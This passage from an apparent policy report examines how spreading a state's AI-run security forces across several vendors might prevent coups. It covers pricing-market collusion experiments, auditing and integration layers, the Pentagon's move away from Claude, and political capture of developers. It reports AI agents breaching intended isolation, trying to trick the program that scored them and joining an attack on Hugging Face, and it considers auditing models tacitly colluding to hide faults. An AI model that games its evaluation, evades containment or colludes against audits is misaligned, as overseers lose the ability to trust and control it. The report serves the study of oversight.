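The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only the market with one seller from each developer, which scored 0.02, was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Gemini and Claude together scored higher than either did alone. In most of the all-GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so GPT's negative score is not a sign of competition.

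Lee traces these results to the behavior of particular models. Every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at high prices. After that, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival undercut it, and Claude only 18%. This looks more like inertia than the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found, so some of what Lee measures may not be collusion in their stricter sense. Two auditing models that had both stopped reacting to each other's faults would still serve a state badly.

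Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reached a similar result in a game where two sellers choose how much of each product to make and can collude by dividing the products between them. They rated each run from 1 (competitive) to 4 (severe collusion). Two copies of the same model averaged about 3.0, and two models from different developers averaged about 3.2.

Other differences between sellers matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly used versions of one open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied each seller's setup.

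| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One told to care about the long run, one about the short run | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three long-run sellers | 36% |
| Four long-run sellers | 11% |
| Five long-run sellers | 3% |

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, find that differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in capability did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. They also find that the model and its instructions do not determine the outcome. Agents that saw the full history of rival prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while agents that saw only a summary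 and updated their pricing less often moved towards the competitive price.

The models in Lee's test were the cheapest available, and selling goods has little in common with guarding a parliament, so these market results may not carry over to a security force. But if developer diversity does not reliably stop tacit collusion in such a simple setting, a state should not count on it to do so elsewhere. Controlling what each vendor's system can see of the others, and what the state rewards it for, would probably do more to prevent collusion.

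### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents cooperated through messages on a far larger scale. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with help from Redwood Research.

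Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to understand that program, not to steal answers. The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group, whereas each of the pricing models pursued only its own profit.

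All the agents came from OpenAI, but they ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident therefore shows cooperation among copies and closely related models that had similar tasks and the same goal, but it does not show that agents from two rival developers would have cooperated. METR also warns that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts.

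The incident is another reason to count shares of a force by developer, even when the machines run different versions of a model. It is also a reason to test the barriers between systems regularly, because OpenAI's barriers failed during one of its own tests.

### Would systems with different goals collude?

One reason to expect rival systems to check one another is that their goals differ. OpenAI's agents could cooperate easily because each one's success helped the others. Two subverted systems with different masters lack this common interest, and either could remove a competitor, and perhaps earn the state's trust, by exposing the other.

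AI systems with different goals can still have reason to collude. Two competing shops both earn more if both keep prices high. Likewise, two subverted systems with different masters would both benefit from weaker audits. Even without caring about the other's aims, each would have reason to stay silent if it expected to gain more that way than by reporting the other.

Lee's market shows when such a bargain can last. Each seller earns about 0.20 a round if all four charge the monopoly price, and about 0.08 if all charge the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34 for that round. Suppose the others respond by charging the competitive price for ever, and that a seller values each round at δ times the one before it. Keeping the price high is then worth 0.20/(1 − δ) and cutting it is worth 0.34 + 0.08δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it high pays if

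δ > (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54.

A seller only has to care a little more than half as much about the next round as about this one for collusion to hold. But the bargain depends on a next round, and a coup may not have one. Once the government has fallen, the stronger system could turn on its partner, which would have no later chance to punish it. The same commitment problem gives a presidential guard reason to distrust plotters' promises. A joint coup by two systems with different human masters therefore seems unlikely unless the masters make the deal themselves.

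Auditing is much closer to the pricing game. If A's model inspects B's every month and B's inspects A's, each has many chances to reward the other for staying silent and punish it for reporting faults. Having rival models audit each other, as Forethought suggests, could therefore create the conditions for tacit collusion. Honest models might drift into it as well, because the sellers in these experiments were ordinary commercial models with no secret loyalty, instructed only to earn as much as possible. A vendor's model might have a similar incentive if the state scored it on how few faults were found in the vendor's robots.

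A state could make such a bargain harder to keep by hiding each auditor's findings from the others, much as Keppo and colleagues weakened collusion by limiting what one seller saw. It could also arrange the audits in a circle, so that no model inspects its own inspector. An instruction not to collude would probably achieve little alone. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a written ban reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 44%, while automatic monitoring backed by fines and suspensions reduced it to 6%. But the fines came out of the sellers' simulated profits, and a system with a secret loyalty might not be deterred by any penalty the state could impose.

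None of these experiments tests the disagreement directly, because every seller wanted profit. Keppo and colleagues came closest by pairing a long-run seller with a short-run one, which roughly halved the price rise. A better experiment would have models from different developers audit one another, with goals that conflict to varying degrees. Some groups would meet once and others repeatedly, and some could exchange messages. If the argument from goals is right, models with conflicting goals should report each other even when mutual silence would benefit both. If the bargain reply is right, they should report each other in a single meeting but stay silent when they meet repeatedly. Groups of identical models would provide the baseline.

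A state could gather some of this evidence from its own forces. It could plant known faults in one vendor's test robots and record whether the other vendors' models report them. If reports became rarer after several rounds of mutual auditing, the state could pair each model with one it had not worked with before. If reporting then recovered, that would suggest collusion, whereas a fault that every model kept missing would more likely point to a shared blind spot.

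## The cost of making several vendors' systems work together

Hiding vendors' systems from one another makes collusion harder, but systems that share nothing cannot operate together. Suppose vendor B's border tower detects a truck entering the example country. Vendor A's drone follows the truck to the capital, where vendor C's police robots stop it. To do this, the three systems have to share at least five things, and any of them could differ from one system to another.

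| What they share | How two systems might differ | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | One measures height above sea level, the other above the idealised surface that satellite navigation uses | The drone flies tens of metres too high or too low |
| Target identities | The tower's label for the truck is "object 417" and the drone's is "track 88" | The police see two trucks, or stop the wrong one |
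| Orders | "Hold" means "stay where you are" in one system and "do not fire" in the other | A robot told not to fire stands still and keeps its weapon ready |
| Permissions | One lets any inspector order a stop, the other only a superintendent | Robots refuse a valid order or accept an invalid one |
| Logs | The clocks are two seconds apart | Investigators cannot tell whether a robot fired before or after the order to stop |

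The same confidence score can mean different things in different vendors' systems. If vendor A's model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence and vendor B's is right only 75% of the time, a minister who sets one threshold for both is holding them to different standards of accuracy.

### What each extra vendor adds

Engineers can connect every pair of systems directly, or connect each system once to a common layer of software that translates between them. For n vendors, direct connection requires n(n − 1)/2 links and a common layer requires n. The number of tests grows faster than either, because under the staggered update schedule described earlier, each vendor has two versions in the field at once, so every pair of vendors has four combinations of versions to test.

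| Vendors | Direct links | Links to a common layer | Combinations of versions to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 112 |

With three vendors, a common layer saves no links compared with connecting the systems directly. It is attractive at that scale because it gives commanders one screen and one place to issue orders, and it is dangerous for the same reason.

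Each vendor's system also needs its own security approval, and staff have to learn how it fails. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, expects people who switch models to keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. This problem is temporary for a department with one supplier, but an officer in a force with three could face it at every new posting.

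### The Pentagon's experience

In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yet until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon apparently depended on one developer for secret work.

The Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, took time to add other vendors' models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The dispute over limits on military use kept Claude out.

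*Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), reports that 1.3 million people used the portal in five months. It also claims that users deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement to Vincent in September that the portal did not allow building them. The department may be counting simple saved assistants as agents.

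Removing Claude was harder than adding its rivals. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the U.S. military kept using Claude in the war. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

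Installing another model takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but engineers had built a great deal around Claude. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). The replacement model also had to pass security reviews.

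Many users did not want to switch. Pentagon staff, former officials and IT contractors told Reuters they considered Claude better than the alternatives, according to a report carried by The Indian Express.

The official and unofficial accounts of the migration differ:

- **10 September.** Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that all of Maven had moved "months ago".
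- **5 October.** The department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was about 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks past his deadline. Several people familiar with the matter said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to the report on MyJoyOnline. They also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is difficult to square with Michael's account.
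- **20 November.** Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog's account of the interview. He also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses to allow.

Michael's November answer covers less than the October statement, so although the migration is officially complete, some offices may still use Claude for other tasks. Kahn took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

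A state that discovers a secret loyalty in one of its vendors' models may not be able to stop using that model quickly. The Pentagon kept using a model in wartime for months after declaring its developer a risk. A state already using three vendors could shift work to the other two more easily, but only if its staff and software were ready for them.

The Pentagon has since made it quicker to add suppliers. On 1 May, it announced agreements with seven firms to deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, whose model is Grok. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the contracts were not yet final, and the department did not say when the models would be available. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies,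 so the eight vendors include fewer than eight developers.

Newer entrants told Reuters that the military now brought them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or more. A tampered model would be more likely to get through if the time was saved by cutting checks rather than shortening queues. Either way, three months is a third of the time that the SolarWinds intruders went undetected.

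### Vendor lock and counterbalancing

The Pentagon's stated aim is to avoid dependence on one supplier. The May press release promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and Michael told CNBC that he wanted "diversity of supply", but neither statement mentions coups.

Avoiding vendor lock-in and preventing coups call for different designs. A department worried about lock-in wants to be able to move work between models quickly, preferably from one control panel. But whoever held that panel could also move all the work to the most obedient model, so a state worried about coups should want nobody to have it. Buying from eight firms and running all their models through one system would satisfy the department but leave the state vulnerable to a coup.

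### Who runs the common layer

The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven but kept Maven itself. In March, as the migration away from Claude began, it designated Maven a "program of record", which makes the system easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other US national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, and NATO has also acquired the system. The dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to use more developers, but probably left it more dependent on one integrator, Palantir.

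Someone who controls a common layer in an automated force can misuse the force without subverting any AI model. They can decide which model gets each task, change the information it receives, edit its answers before a commander reads them, and send orders themselves. For example, a plotter could order all three vendors' robots to clear the square outside parliament, using credentials that each robot accepts, while the police chief's map showed every robot still in its depot.

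Maven does not give anyone this much power today. Kahn said in March that the Pentagon had not connected Claude to anything that could launch a weapon, and human officers still approve the targets. The greater danger for now is false or selective information. Palantir supplies Maven and, according to the BBC report, operates it, so the government may have to rely on the company to notice tampering.

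The earlier figures show how much protection a common layer can undo. Suppose that three vendors' systems and the layer each have a 5% chance of serving a plotter, and that these risks are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least a third of the force is compromised | Chance that all of it is |
|---|---|---|
| Three vendors, no layer | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three vendors, one common layer | 18.5% | About 5% |
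| Three vendors, each with its own layer | 26.5% | 0.09% |

If the vendors' systems all connect through one common layer, the whole force is as easy to hijack as if a single vendor had supplied everything. Separate layers make a plotter more likely to gain a third of the force, because there are more places to attack, but much less likely to gain all of it.

The same integrator may also work for both the army and domestic agencies. Palantir has long supplied investigation software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which has armed officers, and in 2025 ICE agreed to pay it about $30 million for another system, ImmigrationOS. These systems are separate from Maven and under separate contracts, and there is no public sign that either customer can control the other's staff through them. But both customers rely on one company's engineers, so an insider there might be able to interfere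 with both. A state that counts each developer's share of its forces should also count each integrator's share, which is 100% if one company connects all three vendors' machines.

### Open interface standards

A state could publish the format of every message its systems exchange and require vendors to use it. No company would then own the translation software, and the state could replace its integrator without rebuilding everything. Such a standard would have made Claude easier to remove, though staff would still have had to learn the new models' quirks.

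If every vendor's machines accept orders in the same standard format, one control centre can more easily command them all. The standard does not determine who gives those orders. A flaw in the standard, or in popular software that implements it, could also expose every vendor at once.

A common standard can help, however, if it separates access to a machine's data from control of the machine. NATO's standard for controlling drones, STANAG 4586, defines five levels of access, from receiving a drone's data second-hand to full control, including launch and landing. A state could give each command only the lower levels of access to the other commands' machines. The army could then view the police robots' camera feeds but not steer the robots.

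### A state-owned layer

The state could own the common layer, as Wei and Shu propose. The layer would convert each model's answers to a common format, so that the command software did not depend on one supplier's peculiarities. It would also record which model and version produced each answer, what the model had been asked, and what the humans did with the answer.

Wei and Shu list six things that the state should control: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are shared among models, which versions run, when a model should refuse, what the logs contain, and who gives final approval. This is a good list of what a company could otherwise use against a government, but a president who took over the office that runs the layer would gain the same powers. Wei and Shu say little about that danger because their concern is the supplier. They also withhold their internal methods as trade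 secrets, so outsiders cannot judge how well the layer would resist tampering.

The state could reduce the danger by dividing the six powers. The defence ministry might choose models and versions, while an office answering to the legislature sets the limits and the national auditor keeps the logs. Small devices in the machines, like the weapon locks described earlier, could check for final approval, so nobody could bypass it by editing the layer. A president would then need to control several offices to misuse the system, though he could still cripple it by controlling one.

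Wei and Shu argue that allies do not need identical models, only compatible ways of recording where data came from, applying limits, keeping logs and obtaining human approval. The same approach could work within a single country. In the version of the example country with three independent commands, the army, the parliamentary guard and the capital's police could each run their own layer on these terms. The layers would exchange warnings, requests for help and the positions of friendly machines. They would have no message type for orders, so the army could ask for the guard's robots but only the guard's commander could send them.

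### Deliberately incompatible forces

The most drastic remedy is to give each force systems that cannot communicate with the other forces' systems. Rulers who feared coups have similarly discouraged joint military exercises. A plotter who seized one network would not gain access to the others. But a president with lawful command of every force could still give each one the same order separately, so incompatibility would only slow him down.

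Incompatible forces would fight badly together against a foreign enemy, and might mistake each other for that enemy. They would also be worse at stopping a coup. Suppose a plotter controls 45 of a state's 100 machines and two loyal forces have 30 and 25. In Lanchester's model, the loyal forces win if they fight together, with about 32 machines left. If they cannot coordinate and the plotter attacks them one at a time, he beats the first with about 34 machines left and the second with about 22.

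Equal shares remove most of this disadvantage. If three forces each had a third of the machines, a plotter who controlled one could only fight the first loyal force to a draw, and would have nothing left for the second. A state that insisted on incompatible systems should therefore keep the shares strictly equal.

| Arrangement | Who could command every vendor's machines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
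| One company's common layer | An insider at the integrator, or whoever holds the top credentials | Dependence on the integrator |
| Open standards with one control centre | Whoever runs the centre | Work on the standard, and flaws that all vendors share |
| One state-owned layer | Whoever captures the office that runs it | Skilled staff to build and maintain it |
| One layer per command, exchanging no orders | Someone who captures every command or its layer | Duplicate staff and slower joint operations |
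| Incompatible forces | A president who lawfully commands each of them | Poor cooperation in war and against a coup |

One layer per command looks like the best compromise for a state with independent commanders. If all the commands answer to one president, separate layers would still guard against hackers and company insiders, but the president could order the layers merged.

Even without a plot, the separation might not last, because officers would find the missing connections frustrating and each new link would seem sensible on its own, especially in wartime. The legislature could require an annual test in which engineers from one command try to send an order to another command's machines and report any machine that accepts it.

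## Whether there will be enough frontier developers

Every arrangement described so far assumes that a state can find several developers to buy from. A two-of-three vote needs three, and a fourth or fifth would make it safer for some of the forces to stay passive during a coup. The developers must also be close enough in capability that none could overpower, hack or deceive the rest, and the state must be willing to give each of them access to its secret work.

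### The leading developers in late 2026

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI as the companies at the frontier. Scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, show how far apart some of the developers were in September 2026. Claude's score comes from the Artificial Analysis page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and GPT-6 Astra's from *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Xiaomi supplied the other three scores when it launched its model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

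| Developer | Model | Score | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | No |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | No |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46.3 | Yes |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3 | 45 | Yes |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 44 | Yes |

The table omits xAI and Google. Google announced its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access to it at first.

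Leading developers overtake one another often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to a July 2026 Epoch AI finding reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

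That count includes models that overtook an earlier model from the same company. The first five reasoning models to set records on the index were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. All but Gemini came from OpenAI, so only two of those four changes moved the lead to another company. The margins can also be smaller than the measurement error. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by about two points, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for the two models overlap. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so it gains two points in roughly seven weeks.

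The next group is further behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Every model to reach the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

### Which developers a state could use

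The United States has the most frontier developers to choose from, but fewer than the Pentagon's list of eight suppliers suggests. TechSpot reported in May that one of the eight, Reflection AI, had not yet released a model. Nvidia was to supply its open Nemotron models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing. That leaves OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which offers xAI's Grok, as the suppliers that could claim to be at or near the frontier. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic, whose model had the highest score in September.

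Three developers are just enough for a vote, and fewer may be willing to supply armed machines. Several of the eight companies have said that the military will not use their technology for autonomous weapons.

A European or smaller state could license the same American models. It might then have three developers, but one foreign government could stop all three from exporting on the same day. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but the strongest ones in the table are Chinese, and many governments would hesitate to put a Chinese model in a weapon, even one running on their own computers.

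More American open models would help such states. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) urge the US government to support these models to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its own. Reflection, for example, is taking part in a government-backed project to build models for South Korea. France has its own developer, Mistral, though Goldstein and Salib do not place it at the frontier.

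The most independent set of models available to a smaller state might therefore be a licensed American model, an open-weight model from another country and a domestic one. They would differ in strength, which matters a great deal if one turns against the state.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols, if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for any way of splitting the output. Railways are the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second track.

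In a 2023 paper for Brookings, an American think tank, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that training an AI model costs a lot and running it costs very little, so the average cost falls as more people use it. They added that scarce talent, data and computing power would keep newcomers out.

RAND examined the question the following year in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk. They drew up five criteria for a natural monopoly, adapted to how companies build AI models, and applied them to the market at the time. Several of those conditions have since changed, mostly in ways that favour competition. The table draws on Goldstein and Salib for the first three.

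| RAND's criterion | Why it could favour one company | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | More users share the cost of training | Serving users may now cost OpenAI about five times as much as training a model |
| Sunk costs | A newcomer must spend heavily before it earns anything | DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million |
| Network effects | More users provide more training data | Developers rely more on simulated tasks, which their own engineers build |
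| Economies of scope | One model serves many purposes | This still favours large developers |
| Similar products | Customers have no reason to want a second supplier | Models differ in price, openness and permitted uses |

The first row matters most for the theory because RAND's report treated running models as the less significant cost. Goldstein and Salib estimate that OpenAI spends perhaps $5 billion serving ChatGPT's users, and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train. DeepSeek's $5 million training figure is misleading by itself because it excludes the research that made such a cheap training run possible.

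Goldstein and Salib argue mainly that a company can stay close behind the leader for much less money. By one estimate they cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends much less ends up only slightly behind. For example, if doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times the computing power, performance is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about 0.1. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then get 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of the leader's performance.

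The record since 2023 mostly supports those who expect several frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017 after inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that an OECD index of language-model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. It cautions that AI agents use far more text per task, so the cost of completing a task may not have fallen as much.

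But Goldstein and Salib are mainly concerned with whether customers will get good models at fair prices. A model six months behind the best is usually good enough for that, but it may not be able to stop the best model from seizing a government. They report that three or three and a half companies compete at the frontier itself, and they do not predict more.

### How a small lead could grow

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups predicts that the number of frontier developers will fall. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and says data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A leading developer could also use a temporary advantage to buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them.

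The more worrying possibility is that AI will speed up AI research. Suppose developer B is three months behind developer A, and a model above a certain level makes its developer's research ten times faster. In the three months before B reaches that level, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. B is still three months behind on the calendar, but its model might now be as outmatched as one that was two and a half years behind before the speedup.

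Epoch AI's index shows no sign so far of one developer pulling far ahead, as the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and Forethought points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. A state that relied on public rankings could learn too late that one of its suppliers had pulled far ahead of the others.

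Government funding could increase or reduce the number of frontier developers. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sets out possible futures according to who pays for training, because people disagree about whether private investors can raise enough. A state worried about coups could use its budget to keep a second or third developer near the frontier, but a state that decided the country could afford only one would itself create a monopoly.

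### One national project

Some people want the US government to do roughly that. A congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note presented as rough, reviews the arguments.

The first argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing. Companies that fear losing to each other may skimp on safety, and none can pause alone without falling behind. A single project would have no Western rivals, and by pooling chips it might build a big enough lead over China to slow down when the technology became dangerous. It would also have fewer systems to defend against thieves, and the government could give it the best security available. Each additional developer is another place where a dangerous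 or disloyal model could originate.

Forethought doubts some of the benefits of a single project. China might respond by pooling its own chips, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the project as a race against China, pausing it would be politically harder. A single project would also be a more tempting target for spies, who might start earlier. The government could instead give strong security to several companies. Regulation could restrain the race among American companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's models.

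A single project would remove that scrutiny. No other organisation would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose a secret loyalty. The project's own AI systems would probably do much of the auditing, and they might share the loyalty they were looking for. The government and the armed forces would depend entirely on a single developer.

Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt the project's model and compete to sell it. This would help with prices and access, but a state that bought from those companies would still depend on one developer. An international project, which Forethought discusses in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would give several governments a chance to monitor the developer, but there would still be only one model to buy.

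Forethought concludes that a single project is probably worse overall because it would concentrate so much power, but says this is very uncertain. A single project is more clearly worse for counterbalancing, because dividing command of the security forces would not protect the state against an insider at the project. A state could get much of the security benefit of a single project by imposing the same strict standards on two or three developers, though it would have to accept some racing between them.

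### Measuring how many suppliers there are

A simple count of suppliers treats one with 2% of the machines as equal to one with 60%. The effective number of suppliers corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so for shares of 50%, 30% and 20% it is

1 / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6.

Three suppliers with equal shares have an effective number of 3. Shares should be based on actual use, because a ministry with contracts for three models has an effective number of only 1.2 if its staff choose one model 90% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two.

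The measure is convenient for comparing a force from year to year, but a procurement office should not rely on it alone. The table compares it with the earlier formula for how much of the rest of the force must resist a plotter, assuming the plotter has subverted the largest developer.

| Shares by developer | Effective number | How much of the rest must resist |
|---|---|---|
| Four with 25% each | 4.0 | More than a third |
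| 50%, and ten with 5% each | 3.6 | All of it, for a tie |
| Three with a third each | 3.0 | More than half |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 2.6 | All of it, for a tie |
| 60%, 20% and 20% | 2.3 | Even all of it would lose |

The force with eleven developers has a higher effective number than the force with three equal ones, but it is much easier to seize because one developer supplies half of it.

The effective number is also too high when one developer's model is far better than the others. Suppose three developers each supply a third of the machines, but each of developer A's machines is worth three of anyone else's in a fight. The effective number by headcount is 3. Measured by strength, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, the effective number is 2.3, and A's machines could beat the other two-thirds together. If A's model could also hack the other developers' machines, its real share might be close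 to 100%. The state couldn't learn this from any formula based on shares, so it would have to test it by having each developer's model attack the others' systems.

### Can a weaker model still be a check?

Whether a weaker model is good enough depends on what it has to do. In a fight, greater numbers can make up for lower quality. In Lanchester's model, a force whose machines are four times as effective can match an opposing force twice its size. Stopping the plotter who controls 20 of the state's 100 machines would take more than 20 machines of equal quality, but more than 40 if his are four times as effective. That is more than half of the remaining 80, which is demanding but possible.

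Withholding approval takes even less ability. A model that controls one of the two signatures on a weapon lock can refuse without outfighting or outthinking anything. A stronger model could still deceive it, so narrow questions and separate sensors matter even more here, and the signing model should refuse when in doubt.

A capability gap between developers does the most harm in auditing, because a strong model might hide a loyalty in ways that a weaker one could not detect. Weaker models still have some value for raising alarms, since they tend to make different mistakes from the leading ones. Better access would also help auditors, and Forethought recommends giving them the training data, the training code and the code's change history, because inserting a sophisticated loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there.

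A state could also delay using new models in its armed machines. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, a model released in January should have a rough equal from an independent developer by May. A rule that no armed machine may run a model less than six months old would usually let the state audit that model with an equally capable one from an independent developer. The rule might still work if AI began to speed up research, as long as the followers stayed the same number of months behind, but each month of waiting would then put the state further behind a foreign enemy that did not wait.

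Waiting protects only against loyalties in the deployed models. A plotter inside the leading company could still use its newest model to hack the state's machines, which would be six months out of date.

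## Political capture of several vendors at once

A developer is captured when a political faction gains effective control over its decisions. If one faction captured three developers, all three could follow its wishes even if they had equal shares of the force, equally strong models and separate update chains. They would not have to collude or even speak to one another, because each would answer to the same faction.

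Legal ownership is a poor guide to control. A state may own a broadcaster outright but have no say over its newsroom because the charter keeps ministers out. It may also have a strong hold over a weapons maker in which it owns no stake, because the company depends on it for nearly every sale. A better test of control is whether a company grants the faction requests it would otherwise refuse. The decisions that matter most for counterbalancing are whether to supply the state, which uses to forbid, what the model learns to refuse, and who receives updates. A faction might control which uses a company forbids but have no say in what its model learns to refuse.

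A president needs to capture the vendors only if their models refuse unlawful orders or their contracts forbid certain uses, since otherwise the machines would simply obey him. Capture can also outlast his time in office, because the executives and investors his party favoured keep their positions after it loses an election and has to hand over command of the robots.

### How one faction could reach several firms

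| Means | How it brings a firm into line | How many firms it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The firm drops a limit to win a sale | One at a time |
| Uniform terms | The state writes the same clause into every contract | All suppliers |
| Compulsion laws | The government orders a firm to supply on its terms | Any firm the law covers |
| Investment | The faction's allies buy shares or board seats | One at a time |
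| Export and merger approvals | Officials delay a licence until the firm cooperates | Every firm that needs a licence |
| Personnel | The firm puts the faction's people in key jobs | One at a time |
| Public punishment | Other firms see what refusal costs | Every firm that is watching |

Most of these are also ordinary tools of government. A ministry with three suppliers has good reasons to use one standard contract, and former officials know things that vendors need to know. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, is now responsible for OpenAI's limits on military AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. She might bend the limits to suit the Pentagon, or enforce them better because she knows how it works.

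### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved uniform terms, a threat of compulsion and a public punishment. The fullest account is the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

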